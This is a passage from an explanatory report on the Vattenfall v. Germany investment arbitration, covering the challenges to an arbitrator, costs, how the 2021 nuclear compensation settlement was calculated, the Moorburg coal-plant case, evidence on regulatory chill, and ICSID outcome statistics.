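The second challenge followed on 16 April 2020 and mainly concerned an opinion that Brower had written in 2014 in *PV Investors v. Spain*. In it, he argued that local subsidiaries of foreign companies could sue under the Energy Charter Treaty even outside ICSID. The opinion became public only in March 2020, and Germany said he had prejudged the dispute over Vattenfall's subsidiaries and should have disclosed it. Siblesz disagreed, because nobody in the Spanish case had raised Germany's argument that such subsidiaries have no rights of their own. The distinction is narrow, since both disputes concerned the same paragraph of the treaty. But arbitrators interpret the same few treaties repeatedly, and few experienced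 ones would be left if every earlier opinion disqualified them.

The other grounds were weaker:

- Germany suspected that the tribunal had secretly discussed the Spanish case for years. It inferred this from the eight questions and from the arbitrators' refusal to reveal their deliberations, which they have to keep secret. Siblesz called the allegation "entirely speculative".
- It objected to holding the second hearing by video and to the tribunal's refusal to postpone it during the pandemic. Siblesz left both decisions to the tribunal and noted that even a wrong procedural ruling is not evidence of bias. Shiralkar points out that ICSID itself was running a webinar on virtual hearings that May.
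- It argued that Brower's written reply to the challenge read like the work of an advocate. Siblesz accepted that such a reply can reveal bias, but found that this one kept to the points Germany had raised.

David Malpass, the World Bank's president, rejected the second challenge on 8 July 2020, in a decision that ICSID also published.

Germany's two challenges still gained it time. Each suspended the case automatically, and together they stopped it for about six and a half months. Germany filed the second three days after the tribunal had refused to move the June 2020 hearing, and six days before its last written answer on damages was due. It eventually filed that answer in July, later than the date it had requested in January, and the hearing moved to November. Germany had real difficulties that spring, including a team of valuation experts in Texas who were working from home without their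 files. But automatic suspension gives any party that has just lost a scheduling argument a reason to file a weak challenge.

Delay was also risky for Germany, because a state that loses usually pays interest for every extra year. *Germany’s unusual proposals to disqualify the Tribunal in the Vattenfall arbitration*, a post on the University of Bonn blog German Practice in International Law (GPIL), put the claim at more than 6 billion euros including interest.

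### What the public could see

The public saw very little for the first four years. IISD subtitled its 2014 briefing "Leaving the German public in the dark". The written submissions and most of the procedural orders still appear to be unpublished. ICSID published mainly the ruling on the fuel tax claims, the EU law decision, the documents on the two challenges and the closing order.

Both sides wanted some secrecy. In 2014 the tribunal protected Vattenfall documents that it considered highly sensitive, and in 2015 it made a similar order for German government papers. Anyone outside the case who received Vattenfall's documents had to certify, within five months of the case ending, that they had destroyed, deleted or returned them. Germany asked for an exemption for the environment ministry of Schleswig-Holstein, the state where both reactors stand. The tribunal first refused, then granted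 limited exceptions after two months of further argument. There are good reasons to protect a nuclear operator's technical and commercial data, but they do not explain why the public could not read the legal arguments, as it can in the coal case.

The tribunal pushed for more openness, suggesting in August 2016 that the coming hearing be streamed with a short delay. The parties agreed, but Vattenfall at first insisted that the video not stay online. They later agreed to keep the first and last days on ICSID's website. Video of the 2020 hearing also went online, but the tribunal ordered that it be removed 120 days after the case ended, which would have been in March 2022. Less of the argument is therefore available to study today than was available to viewers at the time.

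### What it cost

Germany had spent 25.5 million euros on its defence by the end of April 2021, according to the federal environment ministry's report to a Bundestag committee (BMU 2021). That is about half a percent of the 4.7 billion euros Vattenfall claimed. Lawyers received 10.7 million and forensic accountants 8.8 million, which shows how much of the dispute was about valuation. Another 2.5 million went to government staff, 1.9 million to other experts and 1.1 million to tribunal fees. The most expensive years were 2016 and 2020, when the two hearings took place. Germany spent about 9 million euros, more than a third of the total, from 2019 onwards, when the case was mainly about the eight questions.

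Vattenfall does not appear to have published its own costs. They were probably at least as high as Germany's, since Vattenfall listed 17 lawyers as counsel at the second hearing, compared with Germany's seven.

In the settlement contract of 25 March 2021, each side agreed to pay its own costs and half of the tribunal's, which included interpreters and ICSID's staff. If the case had gone to an award, the arbitrators could have ordered the loser to pay some or all of the winner's costs.

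## How was the 2.4 billion euro settlement worked out?

Germany paid 2.286 billion of the 2.428 billion euros to Vattenfall and RWE for electricity they could no longer generate, at a standard rate of 33.22 euros per megawatt-hour (MWh). The other 142.5 million compensated EnBW, E.ON and RWE for investments they had made in their plants because of the 2010 extension. Officials based the calculation on the constitutional court's requirements, not on Vattenfall's arbitration claim, which was more than three times what the company received.

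### What Vattenfall had claimed

Published figures for the claim grew during the case. In a 2013 version of their briefing, Bernasconi-Osterwalder and Hoffmann put the claim at more than 3.7 billion euros. UNCTAD's case record lists 4.7 billion, and the campaign group PowerShift (2022) gave a figure of up to 7 billion. Interest could explain most of the later growth, since 4.7 billion euros at 4% a year becomes about 7 billion after ten years. The valuation reports are not public, so outsiders cannot check any of these figures.

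Experts usually value a power plant by discounted cash flow, and Vattenfall's probably did too. They estimate how much the plant would have earned in each remaining year, then reduce each year's profit because money that comes later is worth less and is less certain:

value = sum over all years of output × (price − cost) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here *t* is the number of years after the valuation date, and *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return a buyer would demand for taking the risk. Suppose Krümmel had generated 9.7 TWh a year, as in the formula of 2002, and take a discount rate of 8%. With two made-up profit margins, the whole plant would have been worth roughly this much:

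| Profit per MWh | 2002 volume only (9 years) | With the 2010 extension (22 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 euros | 1.2 billion euros | 2.0 billion euros |
| 30 euros | 1.8 billion euros | 3.0 billion euros |

The extension more than doubles the volume but adds only about 60% to the value, because its profits come late. By contrast, raising the profit margin by half raises the value by half, which helps explain why the two sides spent so much on accountants and argued so hard over electricity prices.

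The valuation date determines what a hypothetical buyer would have known. On Vattenfall's date, 14 March 2011, the earthquake in Japan had happened only three days earlier. By the arbitrators' date of 29 June, a buyer would have seen the safety review, the advice of both commissions and the public's turn against nuclear power. Experts normally ignore the effect of the disputed measure itself, since otherwise a state could reduce the compensation it owed by announcing a closure early. But the effect of the closure law is hard to separate from the effect of the change in mood that produced it. If a buyer in June would have expected stricter safety rules even without the law, the plants were worth less then than in March.

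Vattenfall also had to subtract from its claim whatever it earned by selling unused volumes. Between July 2019 and January 2021, the Krümmel partnership transferred 39 TWh to reactors run by E.ON, in seven batches. According to ICSID's closing order, Vattenfall reported sales of 6 TWh and then 5 TWh in February 2020. Germany complained that the company was subtracting the proceeds from the claim's value on 14 March 2011 and ignoring the later date in the arbitrators' question.

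Proceeds received in 2020 can't be subtracted directly from a loss valued in 2011, because money is worth different amounts at the two dates. At a discount rate of 8%, a payment of 100 million euros in 2020 reduces a claim valued nine years earlier by only about 50 million. The alternative is to add interest to the claim first and then subtract the full payment. The two methods give the same result only if the interest rate matches the discount rate.

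### Which volumes Germany paid for

The settlement required much less guesswork. It started from the electricity that Krümmel and Brunsbüttel still had left under the 2002 law when they closed, and ignored the volumes added in 2010. Vattenfall set out the steps for Krümmel in its comments on the draft law, in gigawatt-hours (GWh, a thousandth of a TWh):

- The plant had 88,245 GWh left, and Vattenfall's half was 44,123 GWh.
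- Vattenfall could use 3,100 GWh through its one-fifth share of Brokdorf before that reactor closed at the end of 2021.
- That left 41,023 GWh that the company could not use.

Of the 3,100 GWh, the Krümmel partnership had already transferred 2,000 to Brokdorf and was to transfer the other 1,100 free of charge. Vattenfall's two-thirds share of the unused volume at Brunsbüttel came to 7,333 GWh, which the company had nowhere to use.

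E.ON's nuclear subsidiary, PreussenElektra, agreed to buy 13,000 GWh of Vattenfall's Krümmel volume at 13.92 euros per MWh. The state added 19.30 euros per MWh, so Vattenfall received 33.22 euros per MWh for this volume as well.

| Vattenfall's volume | GWh | State pays per MWh | State pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunsbüttel | 7,333 | €33.22 | €243.6 million |
| Krümmel, not sold to E.ON | 28,023 | €33.22 | €930.9 million |
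| Krümmel, sold to E.ON | 13,000 | €19.30 | €250.9 million |
| Total | 48,356 | | €1,425.4 million |

E.ON's purchase added 181 million euros, so Vattenfall was due about 1.606 billion in all. EnBW could also take up to 2,000 GWh of Krümmel's volume for its Neckarwestheim 2 reactor. The state would pay Vattenfall the full rate for this volume in any case, and EnBW would pay the state 13.92 euros for each MWh of it that it generated. These payments would return at most about 28 million euros to the budget.

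### Where 33.22 euros came from

The rate was an estimate of the profit a typical nuclear operator could make on one MWh. BMU, the federal environment ministry, described the method to a Bundestag committee in May 2021. Officials started with market prices for electricity, combining immediate sales with sales agreed in advance, as a plant operator would. They subtracted the costs of a nuclear plant that was still running. They then added back expenses that involve no payment, such as depreciation, and converted the yearly surpluses into a single present value.

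The result was 23.25 euros after tax. Because the companies would pay tax on the compensation, officials raised it to a pre-tax amount, assuming a tax rate of 30%:

23.25 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 33.22

Vattenfall could therefore expect to keep about a billion of its 1.425 billion euros.

The settlement used electricity prices from 2019 onward. Vattenfall explains that the aim was to give it and RWE the same profit E.ON could make between 2019 and 2022 by generating Krümmel's and Brunsbüttel's volumes in its own reactors. This follows fairly naturally from the constitutional judges' complaint that E.ON could use all its volumes while its competitors could not. Using the later prices also meant that Germany did not have to accept the higher prices people had expected in 2011.

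The accounting firm Warth & Klein Grant Thornton reviewed the calculation for the government and found the method consistent and the result appropriate. The government cites this opinion in the explanatory notes to its bill for the new compensation law, the 18th Amendment. The notes leave out the calculation, so readers cannot tell which assumptions affect the result most.

The government and Vattenfall disagreed about whether the rate included interest. According to the bill, officials took interest into account. Vattenfall objected that the calculation included no interest from 2011 onwards, and said it had accepted this only as part of the overall deal. Its complaint is reasonable if the loss occurred when the plants closed. But if the comparison is with profits E.ON would make from 2019 onwards, most of the money was not yet due in 2011, so eight extra years of interest would overstate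 the loss.

### Why the 2019 price did not count

Vattenfall argued that the government could not use the 27.83 euros E.ON had agreed to pay in 2019 as the market price, because the constitutional judges had criticised the conditions that produced it. A rate based on that price would have brought the same problem into the new law.

E.ON still brought down the price for the last 13,000 GWh. According to BMU's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag* (2021), the text of the settlement contract, E.ON refused to pay more than 13.92 euros and Vattenfall refused to accept less. That is half of 27.83 euros, probably because E.ON owned half of the partnership that sold Krümmel's volumes, so roughly half of what it paid in 2019 belonged to it anyway.

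The contract also changed the terms of the earlier sales. It assigned each owner its share of the two plants' unused volumes, 47,789 GWh to E.ON and 51,456 GWh to Vattenfall, and let E.ON use its share for free. The parties now treated 37 TWh of the 39 TWh already transferred as E.ON's own and the other 2 TWh as Vattenfall's contribution to Brokdorf. The transfers remained valid, but the Krümmel partnership had to repay the purchase price without interest.

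This refund makes the figure of 1.425 billion euros for Vattenfall somewhat misleading. If the price was 27.83 euros per MWh for all 39 TWh, the partnership owed about 1.09 billion euros, and Vattenfall, as half-owner, would have borne about half a billion of it. Some of the 1.425 billion therefore replaced money that Vattenfall had already earned from the sales. E.ON gained much more from the deal than its small share of the official payments suggests.

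### The split among the four companies

The bill gives the exact cost to the federal budget as 2,428,313,302 euros.

| Company | For unused volumes | For wasted investments | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425.4 million | none | €1,425.4 million | 59% |
| RWE | €860.4 million | €20.0 million | €880.4 million | 36% |
| EnBW | none | €80.0 million | €80.0 million | 3% |
| E.ON | none | €42.5 million | €42.5 million | 2% |
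| Total | €2,285.8 million | €142.5 million | €2,428.3 million | 100% |

RWE was paid for 25,900 GWh that the 2002 law had assigned to its Mülheim-Kärlich plant, which had been off the grid since 1988 because of a faulty licensing procedure. Like Vattenfall's 2002 volumes, the allocation was part of a bargain, in which RWE dropped a damages suit against the state of Rhineland-Palatinate and withdrew its licence application.

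The payments for wasted investments covered work at six reactors, including E.ON's Isar 1 and RWE's Biblis A. The companies had applied for about 280 million euros under the 2018 law and settled for roughly half.

Germany could have paid less compensation by letting some plants run longer, as the constitutional judges had suggested. The federal government acknowledged in its draft law that this would save money but rejected it because it wanted to end nuclear power as early as possible. In a summary for the public, *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*, it ruled out longer running times even for the sake of the climate.

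### What the companies gave up

The environment ministry and Vattenfall announced the deal on 5 March 2021, and the federal government and 14 companies concluded the contract on 25 March. The negotiations were quick. The bill's cost estimate assumes three meetings of about five hours each and puts the government's negotiating costs at 35,316 euros, a tiny fraction of what it had spent on the arbitration.

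To receive the money, the companies had to end all proceedings over the phase-out, including the arbitration, E.ON's lawsuit against Vattenfall in Hamburg, several cases in the administrative courts and Vattenfall's complaint to the European Commission. The parties split the costs of the court cases in the same way as those of the arbitration. Germany did not have to pay a company until that company had filed the papers to end its cases.

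The companies also gave up future claims over the closure law, the failed law of 2018, the new law and the contract itself. They had to make sure their subsidiaries did not sue either, and to cover Germany's losses if one did. The companies could still enforce the payments in the German courts, but they could not ask for more if E.ON's reactors failed to use all the volumes before closing.

In one clause, Germany stated its view that EU law forbids investment arbitration between member states, and the companies stated that they disagreed. The companies nevertheless promised not to bring a case over the contract or the new law under the ECT or any other investment treaty. A company that broke this promise would lose all its compensation and have to repay what it had received, with interest. This protected Germany against a second treaty claim even though the two sides still disagreed about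 EU law.

The payments could still have raised problems under the EU's state aid rules, which had contributed to the previous law's failure. This time the Commission told the government that formal notification was unnecessary, provided the compensation did not exceed what the constitutional court required. The Commission relied on EU case law under which a state that pays damages it owes is not granting aid. Germany was again proceeding without a formal decision, but the new bill set a fixed starting date of 31 October 2021 instead of making it depend on the Commission, as the previous law had.

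The contract also covered the possibility that the Commission would object after all. The parties would then negotiate terms as close as possible to the original ones, and could go to the German courts if they had not agreed within six months of a final negative decision. Germany would have to recover any unlawful payments. If the arbitration was suspended but not yet ended at that point, it would stay suspended until the parties had adapted the contract, so that Vattenfall would not have given up its treaty claim without getting anything in return. None of these provisions was needed before the tribunal closed the case on 9 November 2021.

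### Was the rate too high?

The most detailed criticism of the amount came from the energy economist Irrek (2021). *Zur Höhe der Ausgleichszahlung für nicht mehr verstrombare Strommengen* estimated the lost surplus at 15.59 euros per MWh before tax, less than half the official rate. Irrek averaged market prices from August 2011 to the end of 2022, using futures prices for the months still to come, and got 43.11 euros. He then subtracted 27.52 euros in cash costs, based on Brokdorf's accounts for 2011 to 2016. A second method, which counted only costs that vary with output, gave between 13.73 and 24.47 euros.

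His results would have made a large difference to the budget. Assuming that E.ON still paid its 181 million, the state's bill for the unused volumes would have been:

| Rate per MWh | Basis | State pays Vattenfall and RWE |
|---|---|---|
| €33.22 | The settlement | €2.29 billion |
| €27.83 | The 2019 sale to E.ON | €1.89 billion |
| €24.47 | Irrek's highest estimate | €1.64 billion |
| €15.59 | Irrek's estimate of lost cash surplus | €0.98 billion |

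Irrek calls his figures rough, and they probably understate the profit the government was trying to measure. He averaged over more than eleven years, whereas officials used prices from 2019 onwards. He also left out Brokdorf's costs after 2017, when the plant was buying less fuel as its closure approached. Those lower costs are relevant because E.ON was using Krümmel's volumes in reactors that were close to shutting down, though excluding them would make sense for a plant in normal operation. Finally, his cost figures come from years in which operators paid the nuclear fuel tax, which they later got back. If Brokdorf's accounts include the tax, his estimate of the surplus is too low.

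The 2019 price is stronger evidence that the true value was well above Irrek's main estimate, because E.ON agreed to 27.83 euros, far above 15.59, despite its strong bargaining position. Wholesale electricity prices rose sharply in late 2021 and 2022, so the volumes turned out to be worth more than anyone had assumed in the negotiations, at least to an operator that had not sold its electricity in advance.

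Irrek's legal point is stronger. The constitutional judges had objected to the conditions attached to compensation, not to its level, and said it need not equal full value. A member of parliament could reasonably ask why Germany then paid the whole estimated profit. The ministry answered that parliament has wide discretion and that 33.22 euros did not exceed what the constitution required, but this explains little. Vattenfall had a better explanation. The judges had also said that the unequal treatment would end only when the companies' shortfall was essentially made up, and a partial payment would have left Vattenfall worse off than E.ON.

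In *Die Schlussrechnung*, Hans-Jochen Luhmann (2021) of the Wuppertal Institute, an environmental research centre, accepted the compensation for wasted investments but considered the rest illegitimate. He argued that the state paid the companies that could use too little of their volumes but took nothing from E.ON and EnBW, which could run their plants beyond what the 2002 law had given them.

The price of 13.92 euros supports his point. The government estimated that E.ON could earn 33.22 euros on each MWh it bought from Vattenfall, so E.ON stood to gain about 250 million euros before tax, almost exactly what the state paid to top up the purchase. The government replied in the bill, correctly, that without E.ON's purchase it would have had to pay the full rate itself, and the sale did save 181 million euros. But the Constitutional Court had also allowed parliament to ensure that the companies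 could sell their volumes on reasonable terms. According to Vattenfall, the government had rejected this before 2018 as impractical and likely to cause lawsuits, and by 2021 the companies had transferred most of the volumes that E.ON could use.

### Did the treaty raise the payment?

Luhmann also asked why the large payment to Vattenfall should not be put down to its leverage as the only one of the four companies that could use the treaty. The environment ministry told the Bundestag committee, in a single sentence, that the arbitration had no influence on the amount. The ministry had an obvious interest in saying so, and it would be odd if officials had given the case no weight. Avoiding even a one in ten chance of losing 4.7 billion euros is worth 470 million, although part of an award would have covered losses that Germany had to compensate anyway.

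Vattenfall got the same rate as its German competitor RWE, but its treaty claim may still have raised the rate for both. The government wanted one agreement that ended every case, and after two rulings about unequal treatment it could hardly have paid the two companies different rates. If the treaty claim raised the common rate from 27.83 to 33.22 euros, for example, it cost the state about 400 million euros, of which about 140 million went to RWE.

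The terms Vattenfall failed to get are better evidence of its leverage. The settlement paid nothing for the 2010 volumes, although they were still part of the treaty claim. The rate did not include interest from 2011 or use the electricity prices expected that year. Germany paid for about 48 TWh, close to the 46 TWh that the constitutional judges had estimated in 2016. A company with strong leverage would probably have won something on at least one of the points where the treaty offered more than German law.

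In 2018, the government expected to pay an amount in the high hundreds of millions of euros for unused volumes. The state's bill later grew a lot, but most of the increase can be explained without the treaty. The earlier law relied on E.ON to buy as much as it could, including its own half of Krümmel's volume. Once E.ON could use that half for free, much more of Vattenfall's half was left for the state to pay for.

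In *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, Boué (2021), an oil industry specialist at an international law firm, thought that Germany had given in to a disappearing threat. He argued that Vattenfall could not have expected much more than 1.4 billion euros even if it had won, because investors inflate their claims. He also pointed out that two days before the settlement was announced, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice had concluded that EU law bars such arbitrations, so Vattenfall might have won an award it could not enforce. He compared the government to someone who pays a ransom after the kidnappers have lost the hostage, and suspected that it wanted to avoid a political argument about the treaty.

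Boué was right about where EU law was heading, as the *Komstroy* judgment confirmed six months later. But he wrote as if Germany would have owed nothing without the arbitration. The constitutional court had already ordered parliament to compensate Vattenfall or let it use its volumes, and that duty would have remained even if the treaty claim had failed. An award might also have been collectable outside the EU, as Spain has since discovered. His argument therefore applies only to whatever Germany paid beyond its constitutional duty, an amount he did not try to estimate.

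The treaty claim probably affected the timing and scope of the deal more than the rate. In November 2020 the government was under a court order to pass a new law "as soon as possible" and faced an arbitration hearing on damages. It could have met its constitutional duty with a law that paid only for the stranded volumes, but Vattenfall could then have continued the arbitration in Washington for the rest of its claim. Germany needed Vattenfall's agreement to end that case, so the company had a say in the terms that it would not have had under an ordinary compensation law. RWE and E.ON also took part in the negotiations, and E.ON used them to get its money back.

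## Do investment claims deter governments from regulating?

Investment claims sometimes deter governments from regulating, and the evidence is better for single permits than for national laws. Hamburg relaxed the water permit for a coal-fired power station after Vattenfall brought a claim against Germany over it. Germany paid compensation after Vattenfall's other claim, over the nuclear phase-out, but did not reopen any reactors.

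Critics of investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS) use the term "regulatory chill" for cases where a government weakens, delays or abandons a measure because it fears an investment claim. The term does not cover a government that drops a plan because voters dislike it or because its own courts would strike it down.

### Where to look for chill

Deterrence is hard to document because a measure that nobody proposes leaves almost no trace. The best evidence would be internal legal advice or cabinet papers, but governments rarely publish these, so researchers mostly rely on what ministers admit. Tienhaara, Thrasher and Gallagher (2025), in *Ending the Era of Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, report that a former climate minister of New Zealand gave the risk of claims as one reason why the country had not done more to phase out oil and gas. Mehranvar (2026), in *Ending Investor-State Dispute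 Settlement Mechanisms*, cites Denmark's climate minister, who said that a faster exit from fossil fuels would make compensation "incredibly expensive". These admissions are some evidence of deterrence, but ministers can also cite legal risk to excuse decisions they made for other reasons.

Researchers can compare the drafts when a government weakens a measure under threat of a claim. In 2017 the Canadian oil company Vermilion threatened France with a claim over a bill to end oil and gas extraction, and the resulting law was weaker than the bill. Comparing the drafts does not establish why the text changed, since oil companies also lobby in ordinary ways and French law protects property too. The link is clearer in New Zealand, whose government delayed plain packaging for tobacco while Philip Morris pursued a claim against Australia over the same policy. Philip Morris lost in 2015 and New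 Zealand passed its law the next year, so the claim delayed the law by some years but did not prevent it.

Deterrence is easiest to study when a government drops a measure after a claim, because the claim has a date and anyone can check what happened to the regulation afterwards. It is still hard to work out what the government would have done without the claim.

Mehranvar relies on the French example, as do Tienhaara and colleagues. Both also use an example from New Zealand, though they discuss different policies. Either clear cases of regulatory chill are rare, or most of it cannot be documented.

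### The Moorburg power station

Vattenfall began planning a coal-fired power station at Moorburg, on the Elbe in Hamburg, in 2004. According to Vattenfall's *Request for Arbitration* (2009), which gives only the company's side, Vattenfall first wanted one generating unit for about 700 million euros. The city encouraged it to build two so that the plant could heat more homes, and in 2006 Vattenfall's board approved a budget of 1.833 billion euros.

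The plant needed up to 64.4 cubic metres of river water a second for cooling and would return it at up to 30°C. In April 2007 Hamburg's environment authority wrote that warming the river this much would seriously harm its ecology and that it could not grant a water permit. It changed its mind within weeks. In a deal with the city that November, Vattenfall promised to return cooler water, supply more district heating and install a plant to capture carbon dioxide, and the city let the company start building the same day. Bernasconi (2009) points out in *Background paper on Vattenfall v. Germany arbitration*, a study for Greenpeace Germany, that the deal still depended on the final permit.

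Hamburg held an election in February 2008. The Greens had campaigned to stop the plant, and after the vote they joined a coalition with the Christian Democrats and took over the environment authority. Vattenfall went to Hamburg's Higher Administrative Court in April to force a decision. On 30 September the authority granted the permits, with strict conditions on water:

- The amount of water the plant could take depended on the river's flow. Even at an average flow it could not take the full amount.
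- The limits on the temperature of the returned water and on the river's oxygen level were tighter than Vattenfall expected from the 2007 deal.
- Vattenfall had to monitor a new fish ladder for two years before starting the plant, instead of one.

Vattenfall estimated that the conditions would cut the plant's yearly output by about 45% and force it to shut down for days or weeks in summer. In April 2009 it claimed about 1.4 billion euros under the Energy Charter Treaty, alleging unfair treatment and indirect expropriation. According to Bernasconi, Hamburg argued in its defence that the EU's Water Framework Directive required the conditions and that other industry along the Elbe faced similar ones.

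Germany and Vattenfall signed a settlement on 25 August 2010, before any tribunal decided who was right. The arbitrators recorded it as an award on 11 March 2011, the day of the Fukushima accident. Under the terms reproduced in ICSID's *Award* (2011), Hamburg had to issue a modified water permit that took effect immediately, and to release Vattenfall from its 2007 promises to lay district heating pipes and build a cooler for the water it discharged. Germany admitted no liability, and the agreement provides for no payment to the company.

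Hamburg seems to have accepted a technical fix that let the plant produce more electricity but protected the river less than environmentalists wanted. Vattenfall planned a cooling tower, which reduces the plant's need for river water. In *Einwendung*, a formal objection from an environmental group, Nix (2010) complained that the water permit required the tower only in extreme situations and asked for it to run all year. A campaign page, *Vattenfall vs. Germany I*, slightly overstates the outcome by describing it as Hamburg dropping its additional environmental requirements.

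The plant opened in February 2014. In April 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken EU environmental law by authorising it without making sure that its water use would not harm protected fish. The ruling makes Hamburg's worry about the river look justified, though it does not prove that the settlement caused the breach.

Moorburg is good evidence that a government can weaken a measure after a claim, but Vattenfall was also suing in Hamburg, and the same settlement ended that lawsuit. The city might have relaxed the permit anyway if it expected to lose in its own court. The arbitration still added pressure, because the federal government would have had to pay any award. Only Hamburg could change the permit, so the federal government had a strong reason to want the city to relax it. Releasing Vattenfall from the 2007 promises also went further than correcting the 2008 conditions,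 since the company had accepted those promises in order to start construction, though the cooling tower may have made the discharge cooler unnecessary.

### Why the reactors closed anyway

The Bundestag passed the nuclear closure law less than four months after the Moorburg award. Vattenfall had just claimed 1.4 billion euros from Germany under the same treaty, yet the law closed two of the company's reactors without providing compensation. Shiralkar notes that when the government settled the nuclear case in 2021, it confirmed that the phase-out would be complete by the end of 2022. The energy crisis, not Vattenfall's claim, kept the last three reactors running until April 2023.

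The two measures differed in how easily the government could make concessions on them to settle a claim. Hamburg could give Vattenfall much of what it wanted by issuing a new permit, at no direct cost to any budget. Reopening Krümmel would have required a new law from a parliament that had voted for closure by a large majority, so the government could realistically offer only money.

The German case does not show that investment claims never affect laws. Few measures have as much public support as the phase-out had after Fukushima, and Germany could afford to pay. A poorer government with a less popular measure might have decided differently.

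### The regulations that changed after a claim

Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2021), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, measured how often governments drop regulations that investors have challenged. From UNCTAD's list of 809 claims between 1987 and 2017, they kept the 370 that disputed a specific law, decree or ruling, including Vattenfall's nuclear claim. They excluded disputes over broken contracts, for example, because those do not concern a regulation. By 2018, the regulation had moved towards what the investor wanted in 87 of the 370 cases, or 24%.

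| Outcome of the claim | Claims | Regulation abandoned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor won | 113 | 37 | 33% |
| Settled | 45 | 17 | 38% |
| State won | 99 | 20 | 20% |
| Still pending | 113 | 13 | 12% |
| Total | 370 | 87 | 24% |

In 20 cases the state won and still abandoned the regulation, so losing cannot be the whole explanation. Moehlecke and colleagues think the main reason is trade. A multinational company that sues may also cut back its orders from local suppliers, and they find that trade in parts and services falls substantially after claims. In their model, a government keeps a regulation only if

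benefit > cost of the arbitration + cost of lost trade

A government has to guess all three before it adopts the regulation. If the costs turn out higher than expected, it may sensibly drop a measure it was right to try. Vattenfall had little of this kind of leverage because it could not move its power plants.

The figure of 24% could be too high. "Abandoned" covers regulations that parliament repealed or amended, but also those that a national court struck down or that expired. Expiry was the most common reason. Argentina's emergency law of 2002, which expired in 2018, drew 25 claims. If all 25 are among the 87, the rate for the other claims is 62 out of 345, or 18%.

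The 24% could also be too low, because it treats as unchanged 134 regulations whose outcome Moehlecke and colleagues could not establish. Leaving these out would raise the rate to more than a third. (Their separate counts of changed, unchanged and unclear regulations add up to more than 370, so these categories need some caution.) Their data also exclude any measure that a government gave up before the investor filed a claim.

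A bigger problem is that Moehlecke and colleagues don't compare the disputed regulations with similar ones that nobody challenged. Governments amend laws all the time, and an expensive or badly drafted law is more likely both to provoke a claim and to be amended. Germany's parliament, for example, voted in 2018 to compensate Vattenfall, but it did so because the Federal Constitutional Court had told it to correct the nuclear law. Moehlecke and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their evidence "speaks to correlation rather than causality". Their figure is best read as how often a disputed regulation later changes in the investor's favor, whatever the reason.

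### How often investors win

Investors have won something in about half of the cases that ICSID tribunals have decided. The table combines all-time figures from ICSID (2026) with ICSID's results for 2025 and those for the year to June 2026 from a law firm's summary, HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026).

| Cases decided by a tribunal | 1972 to 2025 | 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
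|---|---|---|---|
| Claim upheld in part or in full | 49% | 53% | 37% |
| All claims rejected on the merits | 29% | 31% | 40% |
| No jurisdiction | 20% | 11% | 18% |
| Claim manifestly without legal merit | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| No damages awarded | 55% | 60% | 70% |

The latest figures look much better for governments, but the last two columns overlap by six months and are based on few cases. ICSID concluded only 83 proceedings in the year to June 2026. Investors' success rate was 57% twelve months earlier.

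Investors who win usually get much less than they asked for. In two thirds of the cases with damages, the tribunal awarded half of the claim or less. If each award is assumed to fall in the middle of its range in ICSID's figures, an investor whose case reaches a decision can expect about 18 cents for every euro claimed. At that rate, the Moorburg claim was worth roughly 260 million euros when Vattenfall filed it. This crude average suggests how a government might weigh fighting a case against relaxing a water permit.

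Finance ministries also worry about rare but very large awards. About one decided case in ten has led to damages of 100 million dollars or more. Mehranvar counts 18 publicly known awards above a billion dollars under all arbitration rules, including one of 6 billion against Pakistan over a copper mine that had never operated. None of these percentages cover settlements. About a third of ICSID cases end without a tribunal's decision, as both of Vattenfall's did, and settlement terms can include a change in the regulation.

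### The argument over TTIP and CETA

The EU and the United States began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) in July 2013, when Vattenfall's nuclear claim was barely a year old. The EU was also finishing a trade agreement with Canada, known as CETA. Both agreements were supposed to include ISDS, which most Germans had never heard of. Campaigners could now point to a foreign company demanding billions from Germany over a popular decision of its parliament. TNI's *Background to the new dispute Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* (2013), a campaign paper, explained both of Vattenfall's cases for this audience three months after the TTIP talks began.

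The case suited the campaign because it contradicted the usual defence of investment treaties, that they protect companies from weak courts in poor countries. Germany's economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, argued in 2014 that countries with reliable courts did not need ISDS between them. The European Commission's public consultation that year received about 150,000 replies, the great majority of them prepared objections sent through campaign websites.

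In 2015 the Commission proposed replacing traditional ISDS with a permanent investment court with appointed judges and an appeal stage. Canada accepted this for CETA in early 2016. The agreement also confirms that a government does not breach its obligations to investors merely by changing a law in a way that hurts them. Most of CETA has applied since 2017, but the investment court can start work only after every EU member state has ratified the agreement. The TTIP talks stopped at the end of 2016, for reasons that went far beyond investment.

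It is impossible to say how much of this was due to Vattenfall, since opposition to ISDS was growing in many countries. Campaigners also used the case somewhat loosely. It showed that a treaty can make a phase-out expensive, but Germany went ahead with the phase-out anyway. Moorburg was the better example of regulatory chill, because a German authority relaxed its rules there. People still use the nuclear case loosely. For example, Mehranvar cites a 2021 award in it as an example of arbitrators stretching the treaty's protections, although the tribunal never ruled on the alleged breaches.

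### Claims over coal

The Netherlands passed a law in 2019 that bans coal-fired electricity from 2030. Two German utilities, RWE and Uniper, argued that they had expected to burn coal in their Dutch power stations for about 40 years. In February 2021, a month before Vattenfall settled, RWE filed a claim at ICSID under the Energy Charter Treaty for 1.4 billion euros, as the campaign group SOMO recounts in *Energy giant RWE withdraws billion-euro claim against the Netherlands*. Uniper also filed a claim under the treaty, and both companies sued in the Dutch courts as well.

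The Dutch government took the unusual step of challenging the arbitration claims in the companies' home courts. In September 2022 a court in Cologne ruled that neither company could use ICSID, according to Bloomberg Law's *RWE, Uniper Can’t Sue Netherlands Over Forced Coal Exit* (2022). A few months later a Dutch court rejected the companies' claims for damages, finding that the ban was proportionate and took enough account of the owners' interests, DutchNews.nl (2022) reported.

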